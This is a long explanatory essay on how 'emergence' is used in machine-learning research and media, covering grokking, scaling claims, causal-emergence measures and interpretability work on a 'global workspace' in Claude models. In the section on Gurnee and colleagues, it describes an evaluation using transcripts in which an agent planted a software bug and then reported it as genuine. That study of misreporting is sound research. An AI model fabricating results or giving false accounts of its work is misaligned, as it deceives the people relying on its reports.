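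1. *Scaling*: adding more components of the same general kind leads to a new internal organisation, which one can describe more simply.
2. *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
3. *Compression*: the system contains compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
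4. *Novel bases*: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. The sines and cosines in the modular-addition network look like a good example.
5. *Generalisation*: abilities that come from one task help to solve different tasks.

A jump in a benchmark score alone meets none of these conditions, since scaling and criticality both require a new internal organisation. Krakauer and colleagues compare such a jump to a computer program that works only when complete. Its performance may rise sharply when the programmer adds the last loop, but the improvement isn't emergent.

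Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to *double descent*, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. Some researchers have proposed it as an example of emergence, but simple linear regression can show the same curve. Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that study's image-processing networks, the peak of the curve coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the weights, and they accept the result as an emergent capability.

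### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Learning systems create a further problem, because their complexity may come from outside. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence *knowledge-out* when simple parts with simple interactions produce complex results. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of the way its atoms interact, and nobody designed or trained it to do so. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system draws its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do.

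Chalmers had made a similar distinction in his 1990 note. He felt it was wrong to call the computations of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, emergent relative to the computer's circuits, because the programmer has arranged those simple circuits in a complicated way. Neural networks seemed to him more like the Game of Life, with simple parts in a simple organisation. That describes an untrained network and its learning rule well, but a trained language model is closer to the COBOL program, because its complicated arrangement of weights comes largely from text that people wrote.

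Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Each bird in a flock keeps its distance, aligns with its neighbours and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. The birds evolved these habits in a complex environment, but we can describe the flock without following every bird. For such systems, Krakauer and colleagues say researchers must identify both the local mechanism and the global property, because behaviour alone doesn't establish emergence. In an extreme case, a language model could copy every detail of the world from its training text and never form a simpler internal description.

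They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is "provocative" but incomplete. Claims about sudden improvements, or about abilities the model wasn't trained for, assume that the ability is general, that the model didn't rely on memorised examples or shortcuts, that simpler models lack the ability, and that nobody could have expected it from the model's data and size. They think nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. They consider internal world models the most promising evidence.

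Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few compact concepts to solve a wide range of problems. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt one of its methods to a new purpose by analogy. People can also learn from an explanation. The paper describes work in which monkeys and people learned pairings of symbols by trial and error and developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A spoken explanation produced the same pattern in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated anything like this in a language model, and that language models show emergent capability at best.

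It is reasonable to call emergent intelligence in large language models unproven, because few studies have looked for compact internal variables in these models. Krakauer and colleagues go further and write that there is little reason to expect the models to be intelligent. Part of their case is that the models use a lot of energy, but a system could use compact concepts and still use a lot of energy. Better test scores wouldn't refute their claim, since it concerns how a model arrives at its answers.

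### An attempt at measurement

If emergence depends on higher-level variables that predict well, it should be possible to measure it. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tried this during training, using a measure of "causal emergence" that Rosas and others had introduced in 2020:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \left[\,I(X_t^1;V_{t+1}) + I(X_t^2;V_{t+1}) + \dots + I(X_t^N;V_{t+1})\,\right].$$

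Here $V_t$ is the learned representation at time $t$, and $X_t^1$ to $X_t^N$ are the activities of the network's $N$ units. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. So $\Psi$ is how well the representation predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each unit alone predicts that future.

For example, suppose a network has two units that switch on and off at random, but always match in some runs and always differ in others. Let $V$ record whether they match. $V$ predicts its own future perfectly, sharing 0.69 nats of information with it, while either unit alone gives no information about that future, so $\Psi$ is 0.69. Now suppose there are 500 units, all carrying the same signal, and $V$ is this signal. If the signal never changes during a run and is equally likely to be on or off, $V$ again shares 0.69 nats with its future. Every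 unit does too, so the sum counts the same information 500 times and $\Psi$ is about −346.

Rajpal and Goodman's network was a *reservoir* of 500 randomly connected units whose connections never changed. Training adjusted only a layer that reduced the 500 activities to ten numbers, from which the network had to predict its next input. The inputs came from simulated chaotic systems with three variables. Rajpal and Goodman used the three directions in which the ten numbers varied most as $V$.

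They used a second measure to test whether networks with different settings, such as how quickly their units forget, arrive at equivalent representations:

$$\Lambda = 1-\frac{I(\theta;F(V)\mid\nu)}{I(\theta;F(X)\mid\nu)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the settings, and $F(V)$ is how much information the representation carries about the true state of the chaotic system. $F(X)$ is a summary of the units' activity, and $\nu$ stands for the inputs and starting weights, which the comparison holds constant. $\Lambda$ is 1 when $F(V)$ contains no detectable information about the settings, and 0 when it contains as much information about them as the units' activity does.

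On the training sequences, $\Lambda$ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 over 100 epochs, completing half of this rise by about epoch 8. $\Psi$ fell for about ten epochs and then rose for the rest of the run, completing half of its rise by about epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman also trained control networks to predict scrambled or mismatched targets, and in these $\Lambda$ rose only to about 0.85, while $\Psi$ fell and never recovered. They conclude that the representation first becomes less dependent on the network's settings and later captures how the inputs change over time. The order seems well supported, but $\Psi$ was still rising when training stopped, so a longer run would have put its halfway point later than epoch 40.

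$\Psi$ was negative throughout training. A positive value establishes emergence by this criterion, but a negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts information more than once when units share it. Rajpal and Goodman correct for information that pairs of units share, but not for what larger groups share. They therefore interpret only changes in $\Psi$, which can show that the representation became more emergent in this sense but not that it was emergent at any particular epoch.

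Even changes in $\Psi$ must be interpreted carefully, because the amount of double counting can change during training. On the training sequences, $\Psi$ increased by about 115 nats more in the main networks than in the controls. If the representation's ability to predict itself explained this entire difference, the unpredictable part of each of its three components would have to be smaller by an average factor of more than $10^{33}$. Most of the difference must therefore come from the information attributed to the units.

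A clearly positive $\Psi$ wouldn't be a sign of strong emergence either. $\Psi$ compares the representation with each unit on its own, but the representation is calculated from all the units, so together they always predict its future at least as well as it does. In the two-unit example, one unit alone gives no information about whether the two match, but looking at both is enough to tell.

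## Where have the meanings been run together?

The part-whole and scale-based senses of emergence both draw on Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different". Anderson wrote about levels of description, and why describing a large collection of particles requires variables that describing a single particle doesn't. Fifty years later, machine-learning researchers cited him in papers about the size of models, and journalists and members of Congress soon repeated their claims using "emergence" in yet other senses.

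### From Anderson to "emergent abilities"

The link was a 2022 blog post by UC Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, who was inspired by Anderson's essay. CSET quotes him as defining emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale".

Almost anything can be the quantity that increases in this definition, and Steinhardt's four main examples from AI are of different kinds. Cheap storage and fast hardware changed which methods researchers could use. GPT-3's few-shot learning is an emergent ability, and Steinhardt said that nobody had trained for it. Grokking is a training transition, since only the length of training increases. Steinhardt didn't require emergent changes to be sudden, and kept "phase transition" for those that were. But later in the post he called all four examples phase transitions, although storage had become cheaper over many years.

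Grouping the examples mattered for Steinhardt's argument. He dated them to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, concluded that such breaks were becoming more common, and inferred that extrapolating from past trends would fail more and more often. Sorted by meaning, the same examples are two changes in research practice twenty years apart, one emergent ability and one training transition, which is too few of any kind to show a trend. Steinhardt granted that his list was probably a biased sample, but he expected the point to hold for a more careful sample.

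He wasn't the first to use the word for effects of scale. CSET lists three papers from 2021 that did so. One of them, by Hendrycks and others, describes machine-learning systems as having spontaneously emergent capabilities. It cites a study by Caron and colleagues, which found that attention heads in vision transformers trained without labels traced the outlines of objects, a representation the models had not been taught.

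Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition later in 2022. They write that emergence is "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and trace the idea to Anderson. They then narrow it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They note that people can reasonably interpret emergence in many ways, and that theirs is one of several types in research on language.

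However, the other meanings return later in the paper. Wei and colleagues call every rise from near-random scores a phase transition, a term Steinhardt had used for only the sharp cases. They cite a 1987 paper for the term, in which Huberman and Hogg predicted that the separate parts of a single large AI system would suddenly join into a coherent structure once there were enough connections between them.

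Wei and colleagues also argue that because small models lack an emergent ability and large ones have it, the ability "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating the small models' performance. This follows only if the forecaster knows nothing except that the small models failed. For example, planks of one, two and three metres all fail to bridge a stream 3.5 metres wide and a four-metre plank succeeds, but anyone who measured the stream and the planks could have predicted this.

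In their discussion section, Wei and colleagues call the tasks unpredictable in a further sense, because pre-training didn't explicitly include them. But pre-training didn't explicitly include trivia questions either, and Du and colleagues found that models improved on those steadily from the start. Wei and colleagues use this meaning again in their passage on "emergent risks", where they write that risks could emerge in the same way that abilities have emerged without being explicitly included in pre-training.

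One passage shows that Wei and colleagues don't apply the short definition. GPT-3 and PaLM set records on several benchmarks, beating models built for those tasks, but Wei and colleagues say these abilities are "not necessarily emergent" because the scaling curves are smooth and predictable. CSET points out that the short definition doesn't exclude smooth, predictable improvement. Taken literally, it would count a professional basketball player's skills as emergent relative to the same person at age five, however gradually they developed.

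Schaeffer and colleagues also begin with Anderson, but they read him in the part-whole sense. They summarize him as saying that a complex system may have new properties that one can't predict even from precise knowledge of its microscopic details. They then say that the idea recently gained attention in machine learning because of emergent abilities, as if it were the same idea. But they examine only a model's outputs, not its microscopic details.

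Schaeffer and colleagues are much more careful when they state their own claim. They combine Wei and colleagues' definition with a sentence by Ganguli and others about abrupt improvements, treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties, and question only changes that have both. They also emphasise that they aren't claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### "Not greater than the sum of their parts"

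The news coverage dropped this careful wording and reported a lack of evidence as a finding. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news story from the university's AI institute, begins by reporting that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". The phrase comes from Schaeffer, who told the reporter that he and his colleagues had no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

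Even Schaeffer's own version has little to do with the experiments, which compared models with other models. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model isn't part of the 175-billion-parameter one. Comparing a whole with its parts would mean comparing a network with its own units or attention heads. In the network that adds modulo 113, no single unit can add, but the whole network adds almost perfectly. That would still be true if the network's score had risen in a straight line.

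The story contains other errors. It reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth, but the preprint covers 39 metrics and, for most of them, reports only that no emergent case was found. The story also says that people sometimes call emergent properties "sharp left turns". In AI safety, a sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Schaeffer and colleagues cite discussions of that scenario as a reason to care about emergent abilities, not as another name for them.

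Finally, Stanford HAI concludes that we needn't worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and Schaeffer adds that "we should be able to see it coming". Supporting this claim would require forecasts across a very wide range of abilities, but Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the outputs of existing models, mostly on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, the US government's standards institute, about research on AI safety. CSET quotes them as describing Wei and colleagues' paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". This is too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned how sharply abilities appear, but did not refute the finding that large models solve problems that small ones nearly always get wrong. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring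 could "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". The statistics were also not especially rigorous, as Berti and colleagues complained. Schaeffer and colleagues made a weaker claim in the published version of their paper than in the preprint.

### Systems that "teach themselves"

Television viewers heard about emergence mainly in the sense of "untaught". On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with Google executives. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the narrator calls emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the issues they discussed and says that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have".

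The narrator's example is a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says that with very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". The claim that the program had no training in Bengali comes from the narrator, not Manyika.

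That claim was probably false. BuzzFeed News reported a reply from Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. She pointed out that Google's PaLM was trained on Bengali, which made up 0.026% of its training data according to Google's paper. PaLM trained on about 780 billion tokens, so roughly 200 million of them were Bengali. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reports an objection from the linguist Emily Bender, who asked how anyone could test whether a system translates "all of Bengali".

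Translating Bengali may still be untaught in the weaker sense that nobody at Google set out to teach it, and translating well after so little text would be impressive. But the programme didn't compare the model with smaller ones and gave no record of its training, so the example isn't evidence of an emergent ability or a training transition. CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included the idea that models teach themselves.

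Later in the programme, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used the term to draw another contrast. He said that some people think chatbots just repeat what they have seen online, while others see "emergent properties, to be creative, to reason, to plan". This disagreement is about how a model produces its answers, and the Bengali example does little to settle it. Raia Hadsell of DeepMind came closest to the older meaning when she described players in a simulated football game. At first they all ran after the ball, but over time she saw "coordination emerging in the play".

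A clip of the interview has since gone viral again. NDTV says Pichai described a model that could translate Bengali although nobody had specifically trained it to. But in the CBS News transcript, Manyika gives the example and the narrator makes the claim about training.

### Attempts to separate the meanings

Several researchers noticed the confusion early. In 2023, Luccioni and Rogers listed competing definitions, including "not explicitly trained for" and its near-opposite, "learned from the training data". A later version of their paper, *Position*, also defines "large language model", because the field had no working definition of that either. The two problems are connected because some writers distinguish large language models from smaller ones by their emergent abilities, which makes it circular to define emergent abilities as those that only large models have. In lecture slides from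 2025, Rogers was still asking what people mean by "emergent properties".

Krakauer and colleagues examined sudden jumps in scores, capacities nobody trained for, and internal world models as separate kinds of evidence. CSET separates the complex-systems meaning from sudden improvement with scale, and adds that definitions requiring the whole to be impossible to predict from its parts don't apply to deep learning. But CSET still treats "suddenly and unpredictably" as a single condition, even though improvement can be both sudden and predictable, as in the simplified parity example.

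The mixed meaning was still in use in 2026. Zichao Wei (not the Jason Wei who led the 2022 survey) writes in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) that people routinely conflate the meanings of "emergence" in public discussion. The paper describes the popular usage in machine learning as the idea that a model, "upon scaling up, suddenly displays capabilities not explicitly taught during training". This combines size, suddenness and lack of teaching in a single condition.

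Zichao Wei rejects this usage and returns to what the paper calls the original sense, in which simple components interacting by local rules produce large-scale order. The paper sets four conditions.

1. Each position depends only on a neighbourhood of fixed size.
2. Every position follows the same rule.
3. Nothing outside the system decides the order of updates.
4. All positions update at the same time.

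An ordinary transformer does not meet the first condition, because attention connects distant positions directly. A large language model's grammatical ability would therefore not be emergent in this sense, even if it appeared suddenly at a certain model size and nobody had taught it.

To test whether grammar can emerge under these conditions, Zichao Wei trained a network with 18,658 parameters to judge whether arithmetic expressions are grammatical. The network is a grid with a cell for each pair of tokens, and all the cells update repeatedly by the same rule. Training supervised only one value in a corner cell, which had to indicate whether the expression was grammatical. After training on expressions of up to 12 tokens, the network made no mistakes on test expressions of up to 1,000 tokens. These long expressions had no nested brackets, though, and the network failed on expressions with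 two or more levels of nesting until the training data included more such expressions.

The rest of the grid, which had no targets of its own, developed an orderly pattern. This pattern had a correlation of about 0.71 with the chart that a standard parsing algorithm fills in. When the same kind of network learned two simpler languages that don't require tracking nested structure, the grid stayed almost flat.

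Even this careful paper combines two meanings of "emergence", arising from local interaction and being untaught. The four conditions apply to the finished rule while it runs, and in that sense the order in the grid does arise from local interaction. But the rule came from ordinary training, in which an outside algorithm adjusted the shared parameters to reduce the error in the corner cell. The paper calls the pattern "entirely spontaneous" because the other cells received no supervision, which is the second meaning. A network could satisfy either meaning without the other. Othello-GPT's board is untaught, but it forms in a transformer, where attention isn't local. If someone trained every cell to match the parsing chart, the pattern would still arise from local interaction but would be taught.

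### What the loose usage was good for

Researchers who used "emergence" and "phase transition" loosely have also produced some of the best experiments on the subject. Nanda and colleagues introduced their work on modular addition by grouping together new capabilities that come from more parameters, more data or more training steps. They suggested that continuous progress might underlie all these apparent jumps, and looked for measures of it in a small network that grokked. They found that the circuit for addition forms long before the test score improves. They might not have looked if they had insisted that jumps between model sizes have nothing to do with jumps during training.

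Chen and colleagues also use the terms interchangeably, but in their experiments on BERT they distinguished the onset of grammatical attention from the onset of grammatical ability. The comparison with physics has also led to mathematical work, such as Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's analysis of grokking as a first-order transition. Wei and colleagues proposed building artificial tasks out of several subtasks to see how progress on the subtasks leads to a jump in performance on the whole task. Minniti and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which some problems depended on others.

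Because abrupt learning during training and jumps between model sizes are both called "emergence", it was also natural to ask whether the first causes the second. Baherwani and colleagues found good evidence that it does for copying. Using one word for both did no harm here, because the experimenters measured model size and training step separately.

One way to check whether the word "emergence" is causing confusion is to replace it with a description of what was measured. Nanda and colleagues' finding is then that a circuit forms gradually before the test loss drops, which is still clear and well supported. Stanford HAI's opening claim becomes that large models aren't greater than the sum of their parts because partial-credit scores rise smoothly with size, and the conclusion no longer seems to follow.

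## How does the confusion distort claims that networks develop concepts?

People who claim that a network has developed a concept often also say when it did so, at what size, or how surprising this was. They usually have evidence for only one of these claims, often a test score, and the word "emergent" makes it easy to infer the others. Six such inferences are common, and they are tempting because their conclusions are sometimes true.

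### "The score jumped at this size, so the concept formed at this size"

If every model below a certain size fails a test and every model above it passes, the larger models must differ in some way, but the difference need not be that they have developed the concept being tested. Most test questions require several things to go right, and the larger models may have improved at any of them. Concluding that they developed the concept treats an emergent ability as proof of an untaught representation.

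*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. A hypothetical small model might identify the spider 90% of the time but recall the leg count only 10% of the time, while a large model manages 90% on both steps. If the steps are independent, the models score 9% and 81%. The large model is better only at recalling leg counts, but someone who saw only these scores might think it had gained the concept of a spider.

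The size at which an ability appears also depends on how researchers test for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, describes work by Snell and others (2024) on fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in less capable models. Snell and others measured how this shift varied with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then use small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The less capable models may already have had much of what the task required, though fine-tuning could have taught them the rest.

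To show that a concept formed at a certain size, researchers would have to look inside models on both sides of the jump. The same probe and the same intervention should work in the larger models and fail in the smaller ones, with several random seeds at each size. Failures need careful interpretation, because a probe can miss a concept that the model represents, as happened when researchers first looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

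Gurnee and colleagues made part of this comparison on Anthropic's Claude models. They replaced a hidden intermediate concept, such as the spider, with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5. The smaller model seems to use such concepts too, but less reliably.

### "The jump disappears under a smooth metric, so nothing new formed"

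Schaeffer and colleagues argued that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Concluding from this that larger models do the same thing as smaller ones, only better, confuses the suddenness in the usual definition of an emergent ability with the existence of a representation the network was not taught. Such a representation can form slowly, so steady progress does not rule it out.

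Two of the wide networks that Barak and colleagues trained on parity problems are a counterexample. Their error fell in a roughly straight line from the start, with no underlying jump that a choice of metric could have obscured. The networks still learned something new. They had no information about which bits mattered before training, and by the end they relied on the right ones.

Gradual changes inside a network can also add up to a sharp change in its outputs. Barez and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment by Singh and others (2024), many attention heads slowly came to behave like induction heads. The heads' contributions largely added together, and their total produced the sharp improvement.

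A language model's output can improve quickly even while the heads behind it grow at a steady rate. The model gives every possible token a score, and with two candidates, the probability of the correct one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its lead over the other. Suppose the correct token starts 5 points behind, and ten heads each grow slowly and steadily until they add 1 point, so that it ends 5 points ahead. Most of the improvement comes in the middle of this growth, as the probability rises from 12% when the heads are at 30% of their final strength (a lead of −2) to 88% when they are at 70% (a lead of 2).

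Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. To argue that nothing new forms between two model sizes, researchers would have to find the larger model's mechanism already operating in the smaller one. Schaeffer and colleagues could not check this for GPT-3's arithmetic because they had access only to its outputs.

### "Accuracy on new examples jumped at this step, so the network acquired the concept then"

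Success on unseen examples is good evidence that a network has learned something general. Dating the concept to the moment when accuracy rises can be a mistake, however, because accuracy can go through a training transition without any new representation forming at that moment. Barez and colleagues warn that changes in behaviour and changes inside a network need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

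In the network that adds modulo 113, the general circuit began to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Barez and colleagues mention a similar finding by Zucchet and others (2025), that the attention circuits that recall facts formed during a plateau in performance, before rapid improvement.

It may be impossible to assign a concept a single date, because a network can change how it implements an ability after acquiring it. Tigges and others (2024) found that an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads later turn into another kind of head, which becomes more important for learning from examples in the prompt. Networks can also lose an ability. In experiments on artificial data, they learned to use examples in the prompt, then went back to relying on information stored in their parameters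 while the training loss was still falling.

A probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, because the network can change how it encodes the same information. If researchers train a probe on the finished network and apply it to earlier checkpoints, they may conclude that the concept appeared later than it did. They should train a new probe at each checkpoint instead.

A well-supported account of how a network developed a concept would therefore give at least three points in training for each run: when a probe can first read the variable, when changing the variable first changes the output as predicted, and when the network first succeeds on new kinds of cases. These points could be far apart, and their order could vary between seeds, in which case "the step at which the network learned the concept" would describe only one run.

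### "Nobody taught it, so nobody could have predicted it"

If tracking a variable would help a network reduce its loss, it is reasonable to expect the network to track it, even if no training label names it. The resulting representation may seem unpredictable because nobody taught it, but this confuses being untaught with the unpredictability that many people include in the definition of an emergent ability.

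Gurnee and colleagues made a prediction of this kind. They had been looking for internal representations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. They measured how small changes to these activations affect the last layer at the same position and at later positions, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

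$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The model's last step converts activations into scores for tokens. Combining $J_\ell$ with this step gives one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. A table of rates of change like $J_\ell$ is called a Jacobian, so the researchers named their technique the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They call the set of patterns that combine only a few of these token directions the *J-space*. Reading the J-space produces a list of words. On the prompt about webs, for example, the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

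The researchers reasoned that if the model thinks with words it might say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should also change how it thinks when nobody interrupts. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to base its reflections on ethical principles. The training adjusted only what it wrote in these reflections.

They then tested the model on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. They asked the model to write a progress report, but didn't ask it to reflect. Another model graded the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the special training to 0.07 afterwards. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were also more active in the J-space while the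 model read the transcripts. When the researchers removed 176 such words from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

Nobody labelled these positions in the transcripts with ethical concepts, but the researchers expected the concepts to appear there. The reflections did contain such concepts, so they were untaught only in a fairly weak sense. The result would also be more convincing if the researchers had published their prediction before running the experiment. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. Anyone who says that a representation could not have been predicted should explain what forecasters knew and how they tried to predict it, because often nobody has tried.

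### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues' main claim is that the J-space resembles a *global workspace*. In the neuroscientific theory behind this term, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from.

The researchers tested how changing the contents of the J-space affected outputs. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, and the model then named rugby. To check whether the J-space was special, they split the model's representations of concepts into parts inside and outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they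 swapped the rest.

The J-space also matters more for some tasks than for others. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for the word for "hello" in the language of the passage, the model answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". It still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each position had little effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging the tone of a text, but it greatly reduced performance on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step.

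These results provide evidence at all three levels for many concepts, since researchers can read them, change them, and see different parts of the network use them for different questions. The evidence for the third level is less consistent. When the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as one country for another, and asked several kinds of question about it, the correct new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

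Gurnee and colleagues write that a functional distinction like the one between conscious and unconscious processing "has emerged" in these models. The five meanings apply to this statement as follows.

| Meaning | Is there evidence that the workspace is emergent in this sense? |
|---|---|
| Emergent ability | The researchers do not know how it changes with model size |
| Training transition | They do not know when it forms, or whether it forms gradually or abruptly |
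| Untaught representation | Yes. It is present after ordinary next-token training, and no label specified it |
| Weak emergence | For Chalmers, this depends on the observer. The researchers were surprised, but others had expected something similar |
| Strong emergence | No. The experiments concern behaviour and internal processes that follow from the weights |

Readers could easily take "emerged" to mean more than this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for the general public, introduces the work by describing brain activity that is "consciously accessible". *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, a law firm's podcast by Forrest and Caravello, is subtitled "The Emergence of Global Workspace in LLMs". Someone who knows that philosophers call consciousness emergent might conclude that researchers have watched a mind emerge. That would confuse the untaught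 representation Gurnee and colleagues found with strong emergence, which their experiments could not detect.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from subjective experience, and take no position on how the two are related. Their results concern access consciousness, and drawing conclusions about experience from them requires a theory of consciousness. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, think that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. They write this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, but they also list important differences between the model and people,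 including the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of its experiences.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims that "global workspace" might cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report while most are not, and they find strong evidence for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced, partly because the J-lens selects directions that affect later outputs, which makes it less surprising that these directions also influence many parts of the network. The strongest claim is that the model has the workspace the theory describes, one that connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them. Butlin and colleagues think the findings should make people modestly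 more confident that language models have subjective experience, but they remain very uncertain.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, also contributed a response. He reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, and is persuaded that models have a space for storing intermediate steps. He had already suspected this, because a model that solves a problem in several steps must keep the intermediate results somewhere. He gives no strong opinion on whether the space is really like a global workspace, and says the paper did not change his mind much about consciousness.

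Sonnet 4.5 ordinarily uses the language of feelings when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness. After researchers suppressed part of its J-space, it still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe how a person would feel on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience, whether that experience is attributed to the model or to someone else. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the research for programmers, says the work doesn't demonstrate that Claude has subjective experiences or that it lacks them.

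### "It is emergent, so it cannot be explained" and "it has been explained, so it was never emergent"

These two inferences reach opposite conclusions, but both mistakenly treat every kind of emergence as strong emergence. Explaining a property in terms of the network's parts would prove that it was not strongly emergent, but it could still be emergent in the other four senses. For example, researchers have explained how the circle algorithm for adding modulo 113 works, but it is still emergent in the sense that nobody taught it to the network.

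To claim that an ability cannot be explained from the weights, someone needs to argue that no explanation is possible, not just that none has been found. Those who think that explaining an ability shows it isn't emergent need to say which meaning of "emergent" they are using and show that the explanation conflicts with it. For example, if "emergent" means absent from smaller models, one could refute the claim by showing that smaller models have the ability too.

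Lu and others (2024) made an influential argument of the second kind in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They suspected that earlier tests had given models too much help. Many prompts included worked examples, and many models had gone through instruction tuning (additional training in following instructions). Lu and others ran more than 1,000 experiments, some without either kind of help. In those, only two of the tested abilities still appeared emergent, and they attributed one to knowledge of grammar and the other to memorised facts. They also found that instruction-tuned models could do mostly the same tasks without examples as models without instruction tuning could do with them. They concluded that instruction tuning helps models apply in-context learning, and that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning,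 memory and linguistic knowledge.

This is useful evidence about what the models need to perform these tasks. But "not truly emergent" here means that a model cannot do a task unless it is taught or shown how. A model that needs two examples may still have an ability that smaller models lack when given the same examples. It may also do the task using internal mechanisms that it was not taught, such as induction heads.

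Berti and colleagues note that many researchers use "emergent" for exactly those abilities that models show through prompting, and that in-context learning can be emergent in this sense without improving abruptly. They also describe an experiment in which Elhady and others continued training a model on text in a different language. The model's in-context learning almost entirely collapsed within 2,000 steps, and this collapse, rather than a failure to learn the new language, prevented other abilities from appearing. The result supports Lu and others' view that many abilities depend on in-context learning, and shows that in-context learning itself needs explaining.

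The University of Bath, where one of the two lead researchers works, drew a much larger conclusion when it publicized the paper. Its August 2024 press release was headlined "AI poses no existential threat to humanity – new study finds". In it, the university argued that language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, and are therefore "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". The release also quoted the other lead researcher, Iryna Gurevych, as saying that the results do not mean AI is no threat at all.

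Even if in-context learning explains these abilities, it doesn't follow that the models are safe. If a model needs instructions or examples to do something dangerous, a person can provide them. An ability that comes from in-context learning may still be hard to predict, because one would have to forecast which tasks a future model can learn from a prompt. The experiments also tested particular models that existed at the time, while the headline was about AI in general. The paper does weaken one argument for worrying, which is that models had already shown sudden reasoning abilities that nobody had prompted them to use.

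To support a claim about safety, researchers would have to measure dangerous behaviour under the instructions, examples and further training that users could realistically provide, whether or not the behaviour is called emergent. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Jones and others (2025) that comes closer to this. Jones's team estimated how likely different queries were to produce harmful responses, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the sample of queries grew, so the team could use a small sample to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries.

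### The dispute about analogies

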